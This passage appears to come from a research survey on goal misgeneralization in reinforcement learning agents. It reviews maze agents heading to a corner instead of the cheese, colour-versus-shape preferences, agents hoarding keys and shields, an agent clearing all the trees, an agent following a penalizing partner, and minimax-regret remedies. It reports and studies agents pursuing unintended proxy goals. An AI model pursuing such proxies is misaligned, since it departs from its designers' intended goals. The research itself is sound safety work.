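Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, each active in certain contexts. This describes their agent better than saying it learned to go to the corner. During training, the cheese could be on any open square in a 5 × 5 region, so an agent that went to the corner and stopped would often have received no reward. It had to reach the right part of the maze and then find the cheese there, and outside training it shows both habits. The agent trained with the cheese in a single square needed only the first habit, and "go to the corner" still describes it adequately.

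The evidence for two separate goals inside the network is weaker. An agent whose only goal was to reach cheese might also head for the top right when it failed to account for cheese in an unfamiliar place, because cheese had always been there. Most of the successful edits seem to change where the network registers cheese, which would redirect an agent whether it had one goal or two. The researchers found channels that track the cheese but none that represent the corner. The top-right vector is a difference between two whole sets of activations, and it works in only one direction.

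The one-goal reading also has a difficulty, because channels in the middle of the network track the cheese even where it never appeared in training. If the network has this information, something must stop it from determining the route. The forum post *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked for the cause in the last convolutional layer, where some channels appear to represent directions. When the activations of channel 73 were high at a decision square, the agent went right in 98% of cases. Going right always led to the cheese when the cheese was in its training region, but when it was elsewhere, going right led to it in only about a third of cases and to the corner in the rest.

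Channel 121 did the same for "up". Setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards, but not that it represents a desire for the corner, because almost anything that discouraged upward moves would help in mazes like these.

The post suggests that many such components each push for one action and that the strongest combined push wins. On this account, the cheese and the corner compete through shared direction channels, and the question of how many goals the agent has may have no definite answer. Shard theory is the idea that an agent consists of influences on its decisions that switch on in particular contexts. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, another study of a maze-solving network, notes that what a "shard" is in terms of a network's mechanism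 is still an open question.

When the agent walks past the cheese, an observer cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it failed to detect the cheese or detected it and went elsewhere. The experiments inside the network found channels that track the cheese, which makes a failure to detect it unlikely, and edits to those channels confirm that the agent uses them. How the network weighs the cheese against the corner is still unknown, and the detailed work covers one network out of fifteen.

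### Later attempts to read goals from the inside

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested one of these maze agents. With no cheese in the maze, it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. To check whether it had only learned to go up, as the CoinRun agent had learned to go right, they gave it a maze where the path to the corner began with a step left. It went left with a probability of 96%, so it seems to aim for a place rather than a direction. They also considered whether the agent might go to the corner as a step towards the cheese. When they started it in the corner, it moved towards the cheese with a probability of less than 10%. Each of these tests used a single maze.

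Work from 2025 has focused more on planning than on misgeneralized goals. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examine planning inside trained agents, the second in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If researchers could read an agent's planned route, they might see where it was heading before it moved, but they might not know its goal, because different goals can lead to the same destination.

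Another option is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method whose policies are decision trees, or sequences of simple tests that end in an action. In a gridworld with the goal always at the top right and lava always in the same place, the tree solved the task consistently, but inspection revealed that it had not captured the task. The agent got stuck on test levels where the goal or the lava had moved, which confirmed this. The study presents the case as goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck fits the description of a capability failure better. Reading the tree exposed the fault before any test did, though a small tree is far easier to read than a network with 3.5 million parameters.

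*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a related idea to a language model that navigates an environment. It extracts the model's plans and its representation of its surroundings from the activations, so that researchers can judge its actions against both what it appears to believe and the true state of the environment. The maze agent should be judged the same way, because a route to the corner is a sensible choice for an agent that wants cheese but has not registered it, and a poor choice once it has.

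## Colour or shape: what a thousand maze agents learned

The cheese experiments tested an object's appearance against its location. Langosco and colleagues also tested two features of appearance, colour and shape, against each other. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that could be anywhere in the maze, then ran it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise usually went to the gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

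Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow line, and the test mazes contain no yellow line, so the training reward doesn't determine which object is correct. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The test is more useful for measuring inductive bias, because "go to the yellow thing" and "go to the line" fit the training levels equally well. An obvious explanation for the result is that pixel values give colour directly, while a network has to learn to recognize a shape.

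### A smaller maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the original result with the original code, but noticed that the agent often could not see the objects. The game draws each maze at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks the image to 64 × 64 for the agent, so each square of the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent that goes to the gem when the line is missing from its image has not shown a preference for colour. The yellow of the gem also differed slightly from the yellow of the line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

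To remove these problems, they used a 5 × 5 maze in which both objects stayed visible at the agent's resolution. They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and purple. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which let them train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

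Agents in each group differed in training only by their random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the training levels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran every agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels for each pair of objects. They measured skill by average episode length, since a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took 96. They measured preference by the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first.

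As with the invisible coin in CoinRun, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured accidental contact by placing an invisible object in mazes with a yellow line. Agents stepped on the object before the line about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a score of 80% as a full preference. The original 89% is not directly comparable, because Langosco and colleagues excluded some of the cases where the red line was in the way.

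### Replacing the red line with a green one

The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Most went skilfully to the gem when offered a yellow gem and a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then gave the same 100 agents a yellow gem and a green line. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents were drawn to yellow, changing the line from red to green should have made no difference, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one. Most agents in both groups kept their skill, but some lost it when the line was blue.

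Their proposed explanation starts from how digital images store colour. Each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and the agent receives these as three separate grids, or colour channels. These channels are part of the input image, unlike the channels inside the network that Mini and colleagues edited in the cheese experiments. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both. Training rewards all three solutions equally.

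One idealized agent might use only the green channel and another only the red. Both are on a black background, where every channel is 0.

| Object | Red, green, blue values | In the green channel | In the red channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255, 255, 0 | Bright line | Bright line |
| Yellow gem | 255, 255, 0 | Bright gem | Bright gem |
| Red line | 255, 0, 0 | Nothing | Bright line |
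| Green line | 0, 255, 0 | Bright line | Nothing |

When the green-channel agent chooses between the yellow gem and the red line, it goes to the gem because it can't see the red line. An observer would conclude that it cares more about colour than shape. When it chooses between the yellow gem and the green line, it sees two bright objects, and the line looks identical to the object it was trained on. If it has learned anything about that object's shape, it goes to the line, and the observer would conclude that it cares more about shape than colour, even though it used the same rule both times. The red-channel agent makes the opposite choices, preferring the red line to the gem and the gem to the green line.

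### Testing the explanation

On this account, the first 100 agents responded differently to red and green lines because the background textures are unevenly distributed across the three colour channels, which can make a line easier to find in one channel than in another. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. Given a red line and a green line together, these agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

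By this explanation, an agent that prefers green lines to red ones probably uses the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, a straight-line fit on the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). The researchers had expected a stronger relationship.

Some agents contradict the simple version of the account. Agent-8894, named after its random seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent that used only the green channel would have chosen the yellow gem over the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that this agent may have learned the line's shape, with a weaker preference for green.

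A further 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so the researchers expected no ambiguity. In that channel, a yellow line looks exactly like the training object, so an agent using that channel alone should prefer it to a red gem. About half the agents pursued the gem instead, which the researchers could not explain.

In another test, some of these agents chose a red line over a green or blue one in more than 80% of episodes, so they stepped on the green or blue line less often than they would have stepped on an invisible object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have mistaken green and blue lines for walls. If an agent avoids green, it might also avoid the green in a yellow line.

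The researchers inferred the role of the channels from the agents' behaviour and did not look inside the networks. In the abstract, they attribute the colour preference to the choice of channel, but in the conclusion they attribute only part of it to that choice, which fits the evidence better.

### Rare agents

To look for unusual solutions, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can find the line in more ways. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and searched the results with clustering and outlier-detection tools.

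Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. An agent that used only the blue channel would behave this way, because yellow contains no blue. Agent-2875 was strongly drawn to purple lines, but did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, although each was identical to the object it had trained on.

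The researchers estimate that such outliers occur at a rate of about 1 in 500. This is the rate for a single peculiarity, and one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. Agents with a peculiarity of any kind are more common. The researchers list ten from this group and dismiss one as a probable statistical artefact, which leaves nine, or about 1 in 57. They searched 22 measurements per agent for anything odd, so a different set of tests would have produced a different list. But chance variation in the test levels cannot explain a strong preference measured over 1,000 episodes.

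Researchers had already found that networks with similar scores can differ in what they respond to. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) trained 15 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. They showed each network an object and measured how often it matched the object to one of the same shape rather than one of the same colour. The average was 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points between networks, although all 15 classified ordinary images almost equally well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in a different maze, and these also favoured shape. The yellow gem result therefore does not show that neural networks generally favour colour.

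Seeds do not always matter this much. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. But the study looked at performance, linguistic representations and phases of training. Agents can match on measures like these and still choose differently between a gem and a line.

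### How many agents a claim needs

Testing one agent in more levels describes that agent more precisely, but doesn't show what the same training would produce with another seed. The original experiment's estimate of the agent's preference, 89% over 102 trials, has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which does not cover differences between training runs. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds, but do not say how many.

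A single agent is enough to show that a training procedure can produce a certain goal. Showing that it usually does so takes many more. Suppose a researcher trains n agents and all of them prefer the gem. If a share p of all training runs produced an exception, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate of exceptions that the result leaves plausible:

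p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If five agents all behave the same way, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an agent that behaves differently. With ten matching agents the limit is 26%, and with a hundred it is 3%. A handful of seeds would probably have given the right general impression in the red line test, where most agents agreed, but in the green line test two seeds could easily have led to opposite conclusions.

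Ruling out rare goals takes much more computing time. A researcher needs about 1,500 agents to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 500. That would take 1,000 hours in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original. Even with 512 agents, there is a 36% chance that none would show the behaviour.

Comparisons between training methods also need enough seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot that differed only in their seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount. A reader could have mistaken this for a difference between two algorithms. The researchers suggest using power analysis to calculate how many runs are needed to detect a difference of a given size,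 and decline to recommend a fixed number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to do this calculation when comparing two algorithms. The same reasoning applies to a claim that one training method produces a proxy goal less often than another. The sample size is then the number of trained agents, not the number of test episodes.

### When "likes yellow" is the wrong description

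The description "likes yellow" correctly predicts how most of the first 100 agents choose between a yellow gem and a red line, but it fails for many of these agents when the line is green. "Uses the green channel" predicts both choices, but Agent-8894 shows that this description is also incomplete. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger had similar difficulty with another simple environment where the goal was underspecified. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain which one an agent chose.

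A green-channel agent that walks to the gem never detects the red line, so "likes yellow" also wrongly suggests that it compared two objects and picked one. Its preference score would be about 80%, the same as for an agent that detected the line and was indifferent to it. This difference matters under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, which would exclude an agent that could not learn to find red lines with a little extra tuning.

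A wrong description can also lead to a poor remedy. Suppose a designer wants an agent that goes to lines of any colour, decides that the current one goes to yellow, and adds red lines to the training levels. An agent that uses only the red channel could find every yellow and red line in training and earn full reward, but it still couldn't detect a green line on a black background.

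## Agents that learn a useful step as the goal

Some agents learn to pursue something that helps them earn reward, such as a key that opens a chest, and keep pursuing it when it no longer helps. This differs from the earlier examples, where going to the top right corner or to a yellow object earned reward only because of how researchers had arranged the training levels.

### Collecting keys that open nothing

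Langosco and colleagues tested Matthew Barnett's idea of keys and chests by adapting Heist, another Procgen game. The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes have twice as many keys as chests.

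In training, the number of keys limits how much reward the agent can earn. With two keys and four chests, it needs both keys but hardly has to look for a chest, so an agent that seeks keys and opens the chests it passes does about as well as one that seeks chests. With four keys and two chests, two of the keys are useless.

In the test mazes, the trained agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Suppose each chest is worth 1, and the agent could open one at step 10 and the other at step 20. With the discount factor from the experiment, γ = 0.999, the returns are:

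| What the agent does | Discounted return |
|---|---|
| Opens the chests at steps 10 and 20 | 0.999¹⁰ + 0.999²⁰ = 1.970 |
| Spends 100 extra steps on spare keys before the second chest | 0.999¹⁰ + 0.999¹²⁰ = 1.877 |
| Never opens the second chest | 0.999¹⁰ = 0.990 |

The detour reduces the return by about 5%, while missing a chest reduces it by half. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training. Delay alone could hardly cause a large drop, so the agent probably left chests unopened. They don't give a failure rate, and a fair comparison would also require the number of chests the agent could have opened in each kind of maze.

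The agent occasionally abandoned the remaining chests and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the top right corner of the screen. This supports the view that keys attract the agent, but the agent also misinterpreted the image, since it gains no keys this way.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. "Collect all the keys, then open all the chests" would fit much of the same behaviour. Once no keys are left, an agent with this second goal would head for the remaining chests, while an agent with the first would find them only by chance.

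Picking up a key earned no reward, so keys and reward never coincided exactly, unlike the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because they are a more frequent target than the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later rebuilt the game to compare training methods.

### Gathering shields after the monsters are gone

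Shah and colleagues built a gridworld in which the useful step is to pick up a shield. The 14 × 14 board starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent observes the whole board and can carry up to ten shields. Its best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

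The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. They used ten random seeds for each length and trained every agent for at least three billion steps. They then discarded the best and the worst agent in each group and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had little experience of a board without them. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroy all the monsters, and the 25-step agents then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random. The random agent's rate is a baseline for accidental contact, as the invisible coin is in CoinRun.

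The 25-step agents did not ignore apples in training or in the test, but Shah and colleagues describe them as failing to switch completely to apples. Their behaviour lay between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields only when monsters are present". As with the keys, the reward gave some evidence against the proxy, since apples earned points and shields never did, but the short episodes gave the agents little reason to learn when to stop collecting shields.

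In a comment on the forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah recalled that the team chose the mechanism in advance and then adjusted the game quite a bit to produce this result. At first, the agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In the final version, each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn. In another early version, the agents seemed to wander, perhaps because the board was so crowded that planning a route brought little benefit. The adjustments made shields necessary and the agents competent, and a designer who was not looking for the failure would have had no reason to combine them.

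### Chopping down the last tree

The monster agents had stopped learning when the researchers tested them. An agent that keeps learning could correct itself, so Shah and colleagues also built a gridworld with no separate test phase and no resets. The agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down on a 10 × 10 board that starts with ten trees. If n trees are standing and n is below 10, the probability that a new one appears at each step is:

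r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(11))

With r_max = 0.3 and r_min = 0.000001, as in the main experiment, this gives:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% |
| 5 | 22.4% |
| 1 | 8.7% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

Over the long run, the agent cannot chop trees faster than they grow, so it can earn at most about 0.29 points per step. To get close to this, it has to leave most of the trees standing. If it chops down the last one, it will wait a million steps on average for another.

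To track what the agent had learned, the researchers took its policy at various points in training and ran it on boards where every chopped tree grew back immediately. They compared its return, R, with the returns of a random policy and of a greedy policy that always goes for trees:

affinity = (R − R_random) / (R_greedy − R_random)

An affinity of 0 means the agent chops about as much as a random policy would, and 1 means it chops as much as the greedy policy. Affinity was measured separately for each number of trees from one to ten.

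At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the board usually had ten trees. As it became more skilful, its reward rose and the number of trees fell. It kept chopping even when only one to three were left, and on most of the 256 copies of the board it cleared them all. It then earned almost no reward for a long period. After that, its affinity for trees when so few were left fell to nearly zero, and the trees recovered. By the end, it mostly left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. Other random seeds produced the same pattern. When the researchers set r_min to zero, trees could not return to an empty board and the agent never recovered.

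Shah and colleagues count everything the agent has experienced so far as training and its current situation as the test. While the agent was unskilled, learning to chop faster always increased its reward, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it made trees scarce, and the two goals then required different behavior.

A commenter on *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* objected that this agent succeeds at the intended goal after a single mistake, and that a more sophisticated system might have foreseen the consequences. The first point holds only if r_min is above zero, because an agent can't benefit from learning after an irreversible mistake.

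Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to its understanding of the reward. By this standard, the tree agent's behavior looks more like a capability failure. An agent that aimed to harvest as many trees as possible over its lifetime, but had not yet learned that a sparse board regrows slowly, would also clear the board. The experiment shows that continual learning does not prevent a serious error, but it is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the monster gridworld.

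The researchers originally wanted to use monsters and shields here too, but according to Shah's comment they could not find a learning algorithm that worked, so they simplified the game. They did not release its code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an independent reconstruction as a Procgen-style game. Its author had trained an agent only briefly and had not yet tested for the deforestation.

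### Following a partner into penalties

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) trace the coloured-sphere example to earlier DeepMind work on cultural transmission, in which an agent learns from another's behaviour during an episode. The environment was not built to produce goal misgeneralization. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) describes how the original team trained the agent.

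The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with hills and obstacles, and must visit a set of spheres in a repeating order that it is not told. It always gains 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 point for each wrong one, and after a mistake it continues as if it had just entered its first sphere. The reverse of the correct order also counts as correct. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a correct order is 2/(n − 1)!, or 1 in 12 for five spheres.

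In training, a scripted expert visits the spheres in a correct order and drops out at random during the episode. The agent has a memory, so it can learn to follow the expert and then repeat the route alone. It gets no reward for following, but a separate training signal makes its network predict the expert's position, which encourages it to pay attention to the expert.

Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds with five spheres and a partner that stayed for the whole episode. They ran the agent 100 times with each of three partners: the expert, a bot that moved at random and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next.

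The agent kept following the anti-expert despite the penalties. An agent that follows it exactly earns 1 point at the first sphere and loses 1 at every sphere after that, for a total of −8 after ten spheres. Ignoring the anti-expert would be better. After a mistake, two of the other four spheres are correct, because the agent can go round the cycle in either direction. Picking one of the four at random would give it an even chance of gaining a point.

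The agent can observe these penalties, but its weights no longer change, so a penalty affects its behaviour only if it learned to respond to one during training. The expert was always right in training, so following it closely never led to a penalty, and the agent had no reason to learn to abandon a partner.

The original team had already seen similar behaviour. When the expert started making mistakes halfway through an episode, the agent kept following it. When a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, the agent kept taking that route alone. The team also found a unit in the network that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it received. This is only a hint that the agent was not checking whether its route was correct, because other parts of the network may still track reward.

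This case may fall outside Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires the agent to be able to achieve the intended goal. The original team found that the agent could not solve the task without an expert present, so it may be unable to work out the order itself.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, shows that related agents can acquire this skill. An agent trained with four spheres in a small world without obstacles first learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to find the order by trial and error without help.

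The agent that followed the anti-expert had trained differently. As it improved, the training program introduced harder worlds, but only as fast as the agent could go on learning from the expert. The team measured this with a score:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

Here E is the expert's total reward, and the A terms are the agent's rewards with the expert present throughout, absent throughout (solo) or present for the first half. An agent that can only follow scores 0.75, one that also remembers the route scores close to 1, and one that does not need the expert scores close to 0. The team therefore designed the training to produce an agent that relies on a partner. The agent earned reward for visiting spheres in the right order, but the designers also wanted it to follow the expert. They had not provided for an unreliable partner, and they proposed training with a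 wider range of partners so that the agent would learn whom to follow.

### When the reward itself treats a means as an end

The reward was correct in all four environments. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse what happens when the reward function itself rewards a useful step. They distinguish a state's reward, r, from its value, V, which is the total reward in excess of the long-run average that an agent can expect from that state onwards if it acts optimally. Holding a key can have high value even though it earns no reward.

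A faulty reward function r̂ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it is a weighted average of them:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to prove that even a small β can produce the worst possible behaviour. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which earns it a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

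Suppose ε = 0.01, M = 1,000 and β = 0.1. Setting the value of the common state to zero gives:

| State | True reward r | Value V | Faulty reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 97.0 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.0 |

An agent that always moves on spends 98% of its time in the common state and averages 9.8 points per step under the true reward and 10.7 under the faulty reward r̂. If it stays at the instrumental goal forever, it gets 97.0 per step under r̂. An agent that maximizes r̂ will therefore stay there, and its true reward will be −1 per step, the lowest possible average. With these values of ε and M, any β above about 0.011 makes such an agent stay at the instrumental goal.

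According to the theorem, this happens for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in other environments where the agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in states with high value and low reward.

A system can learn such a reward function from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position, but common methods treat the choice as reflecting only the reward earned within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these methods learn the value function instead of the reward. They also cite an agent that other researchers trained on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it stayed at the top indefinitely.

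The theorem does not directly explain any of the four cases, because those experiments did not reward keys, shields or following. It would apply more naturally if a designer had added a point for each key, which would be reward misspecification.

Mixing V into the reward does not by itself explain why an agent with a correct reward would act as if useful steps were rewarding in themselves, because V depends on the agent's current situation. A spare key has no value when there are no more chests to open, and neither does a shield when there are no monsters, so adding V would not encourage an agent to collect them. Explaining these two cases requires the further assumption that the agent carries over the values these objects had in training. The same assumption is needed to explain staying close to the partner, which was valuable only while the partner was right. The theorem doesn't show why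 training would produce an agent that carries over values in this way.

The analysis is more useful for judging how much harm a misplaced goal can do. Keys run out, so an agent that collects them all may still open the chests afterwards. But an agent can follow a bad partner until the episode ends, losing more points the longer it does.

The tree agent made the opposite mistake. Chopping earned reward, but the agent destroyed the standing trees that were its means to future reward. A small reward for each standing tree might have prevented the deforestation, although too large a reward could have produced an agent that never chopped any.

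## How many corrective training levels an agent needs

Training levels that contradict a proxy can correct an agent, but earlier experiments suggest different answers about how many are needed. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels had a large effect in CoinRun, whereas maze agents still favoured the corner after training with the cheese spread over a wide region. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of corrective levels from none to all. They also tested training methods that search for these levels, so that an agent might learn the intended goal from far fewer of them.

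### Which levels can correct an agent

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in that level is also optimal for the intended goal. For example, if the cheese is in the top left corner of a maze, the quickest route to the corner is also the quickest route to the cheese.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. If the proxy goal is to reach the corner and the cheese is elsewhere, an agent can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing. One such policy is enough, because several can be equally good at the proxy. Another agent might reach the corner just as fast, then wander on and find the cheese, in which case the level would do less to correct it. If walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy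 earns zero, so the level is non-distinguishing.

In training, a share α of the levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises to β. The most worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, because the agent has almost no experience of the situations it will face.

### Good on average, bad in the worst case

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return over the training levels. It rarely finds the very best policy, so the theorems consider any policy within a margin ε of the best. Let V(π; training) and V(π; deployment) be the average return of a policy π under the intended goal, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy optimally in every level and satisfies both of these conditions:

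V(π; training) ≥ best possible V(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < best possible V(deployment) − βC

This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

The second theorem replaces average return with worst-case regret. An adversary looks at the policy and picks the mix of levels in which its regret is highest. Training then looks for a policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible, an objective known as minimax expected regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then for any β:

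V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V(deployment) − ε

This follows because an agent that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. The policy's regret is therefore at most ε in each level, and at most ε on average over any mix of levels.

Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, every maze is solvable, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes (α = 0.01). The margin is ε = 0.02.

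| Policy | Return with cheese in the corner | Return with cheese elsewhere | Average return in training | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always runs to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The corner policy's average is 0.01 below the best, so it counts as near-optimal and ordinary training could stop there. An adversary would choose only mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, and there the corner policy's regret is fifty times the margin allowed for near-optimality. If all deployment mazes are like this (β = 1), the corner policy earns nothing, while any policy that meets the worst-case condition earns at least 0.98.

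The first theorem shows that a proxy-seeking policy can qualify as near-optimal, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The cheese-seeking policy also qualifies, and the theorem doesn't account for the inductive bias that favours one over the other. The second theorem nearly restates its own condition, since a policy with almost no regret in any level must do well in every mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return in every possible mix must meet the worst-case condition. Such a policy is hard to find in practice.

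The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the agent can open only one. No policy can then get its worst-case regret below 0.5, so a policy with a regret of 0.5 in levels where the cheese is in plain view would still count as optimal in the worst-case sense. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning stagnates at this point, because the adversary keeps choosing levels where regret cannot fall any further. They proposed a refined objective to deal with this.

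### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three 13 × 13 mazes with randomly placed walls. The agent, a mouse, observes the whole maze as a stack of grids that mark where things are.

In "cheese in the corner", the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and at a random position in distinguishing ones.

In "cheese on a dish", the cheese and a dish share a square in non-distinguishing levels and are placed independently at random in distinguishing ones. Only the cheese earns reward, and touching either object ends the episode. An agent would have no particular reason to prefer the dish, so the researchers marked the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in only one. With one grid for each object, all the training methods were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

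"Keys and chests" adapts the earlier key experiment. Levels with 3 keys and 10 chests count as non-distinguishing, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests as distinguishing. These labels are approximate, because the best order for collecting keys and opening chests depends on the layout. For example, a short detour for a second key can be worthwhile if it lets the agent open later chests sooner.

The researchers trained agents with α at 0%, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%, then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. They also checked that low returns came from pursuing the proxy. Agents that did badly in the test still did well in non-distinguishing levels, and in distinguishing levels they tended to reach the corner or the dish, or to carry many keys.

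### Training methods that look for high regret

Domain randomization, the ordinary method, generates new levels from the same mix throughout training. If α is 1%, about one level in a hundred is distinguishing, no matter how badly the agent does on those levels.

Regret-based training adds an adversary, a program that selects levels with high regret. In robust prioritized level replay, the adversary keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. It regularly generates new levels from the mix, runs the agent in them to estimate its regret, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates. The agent learns only from levels in the collection, so it can train many times on a distinguishing level that an ordinary agent would encounter once.

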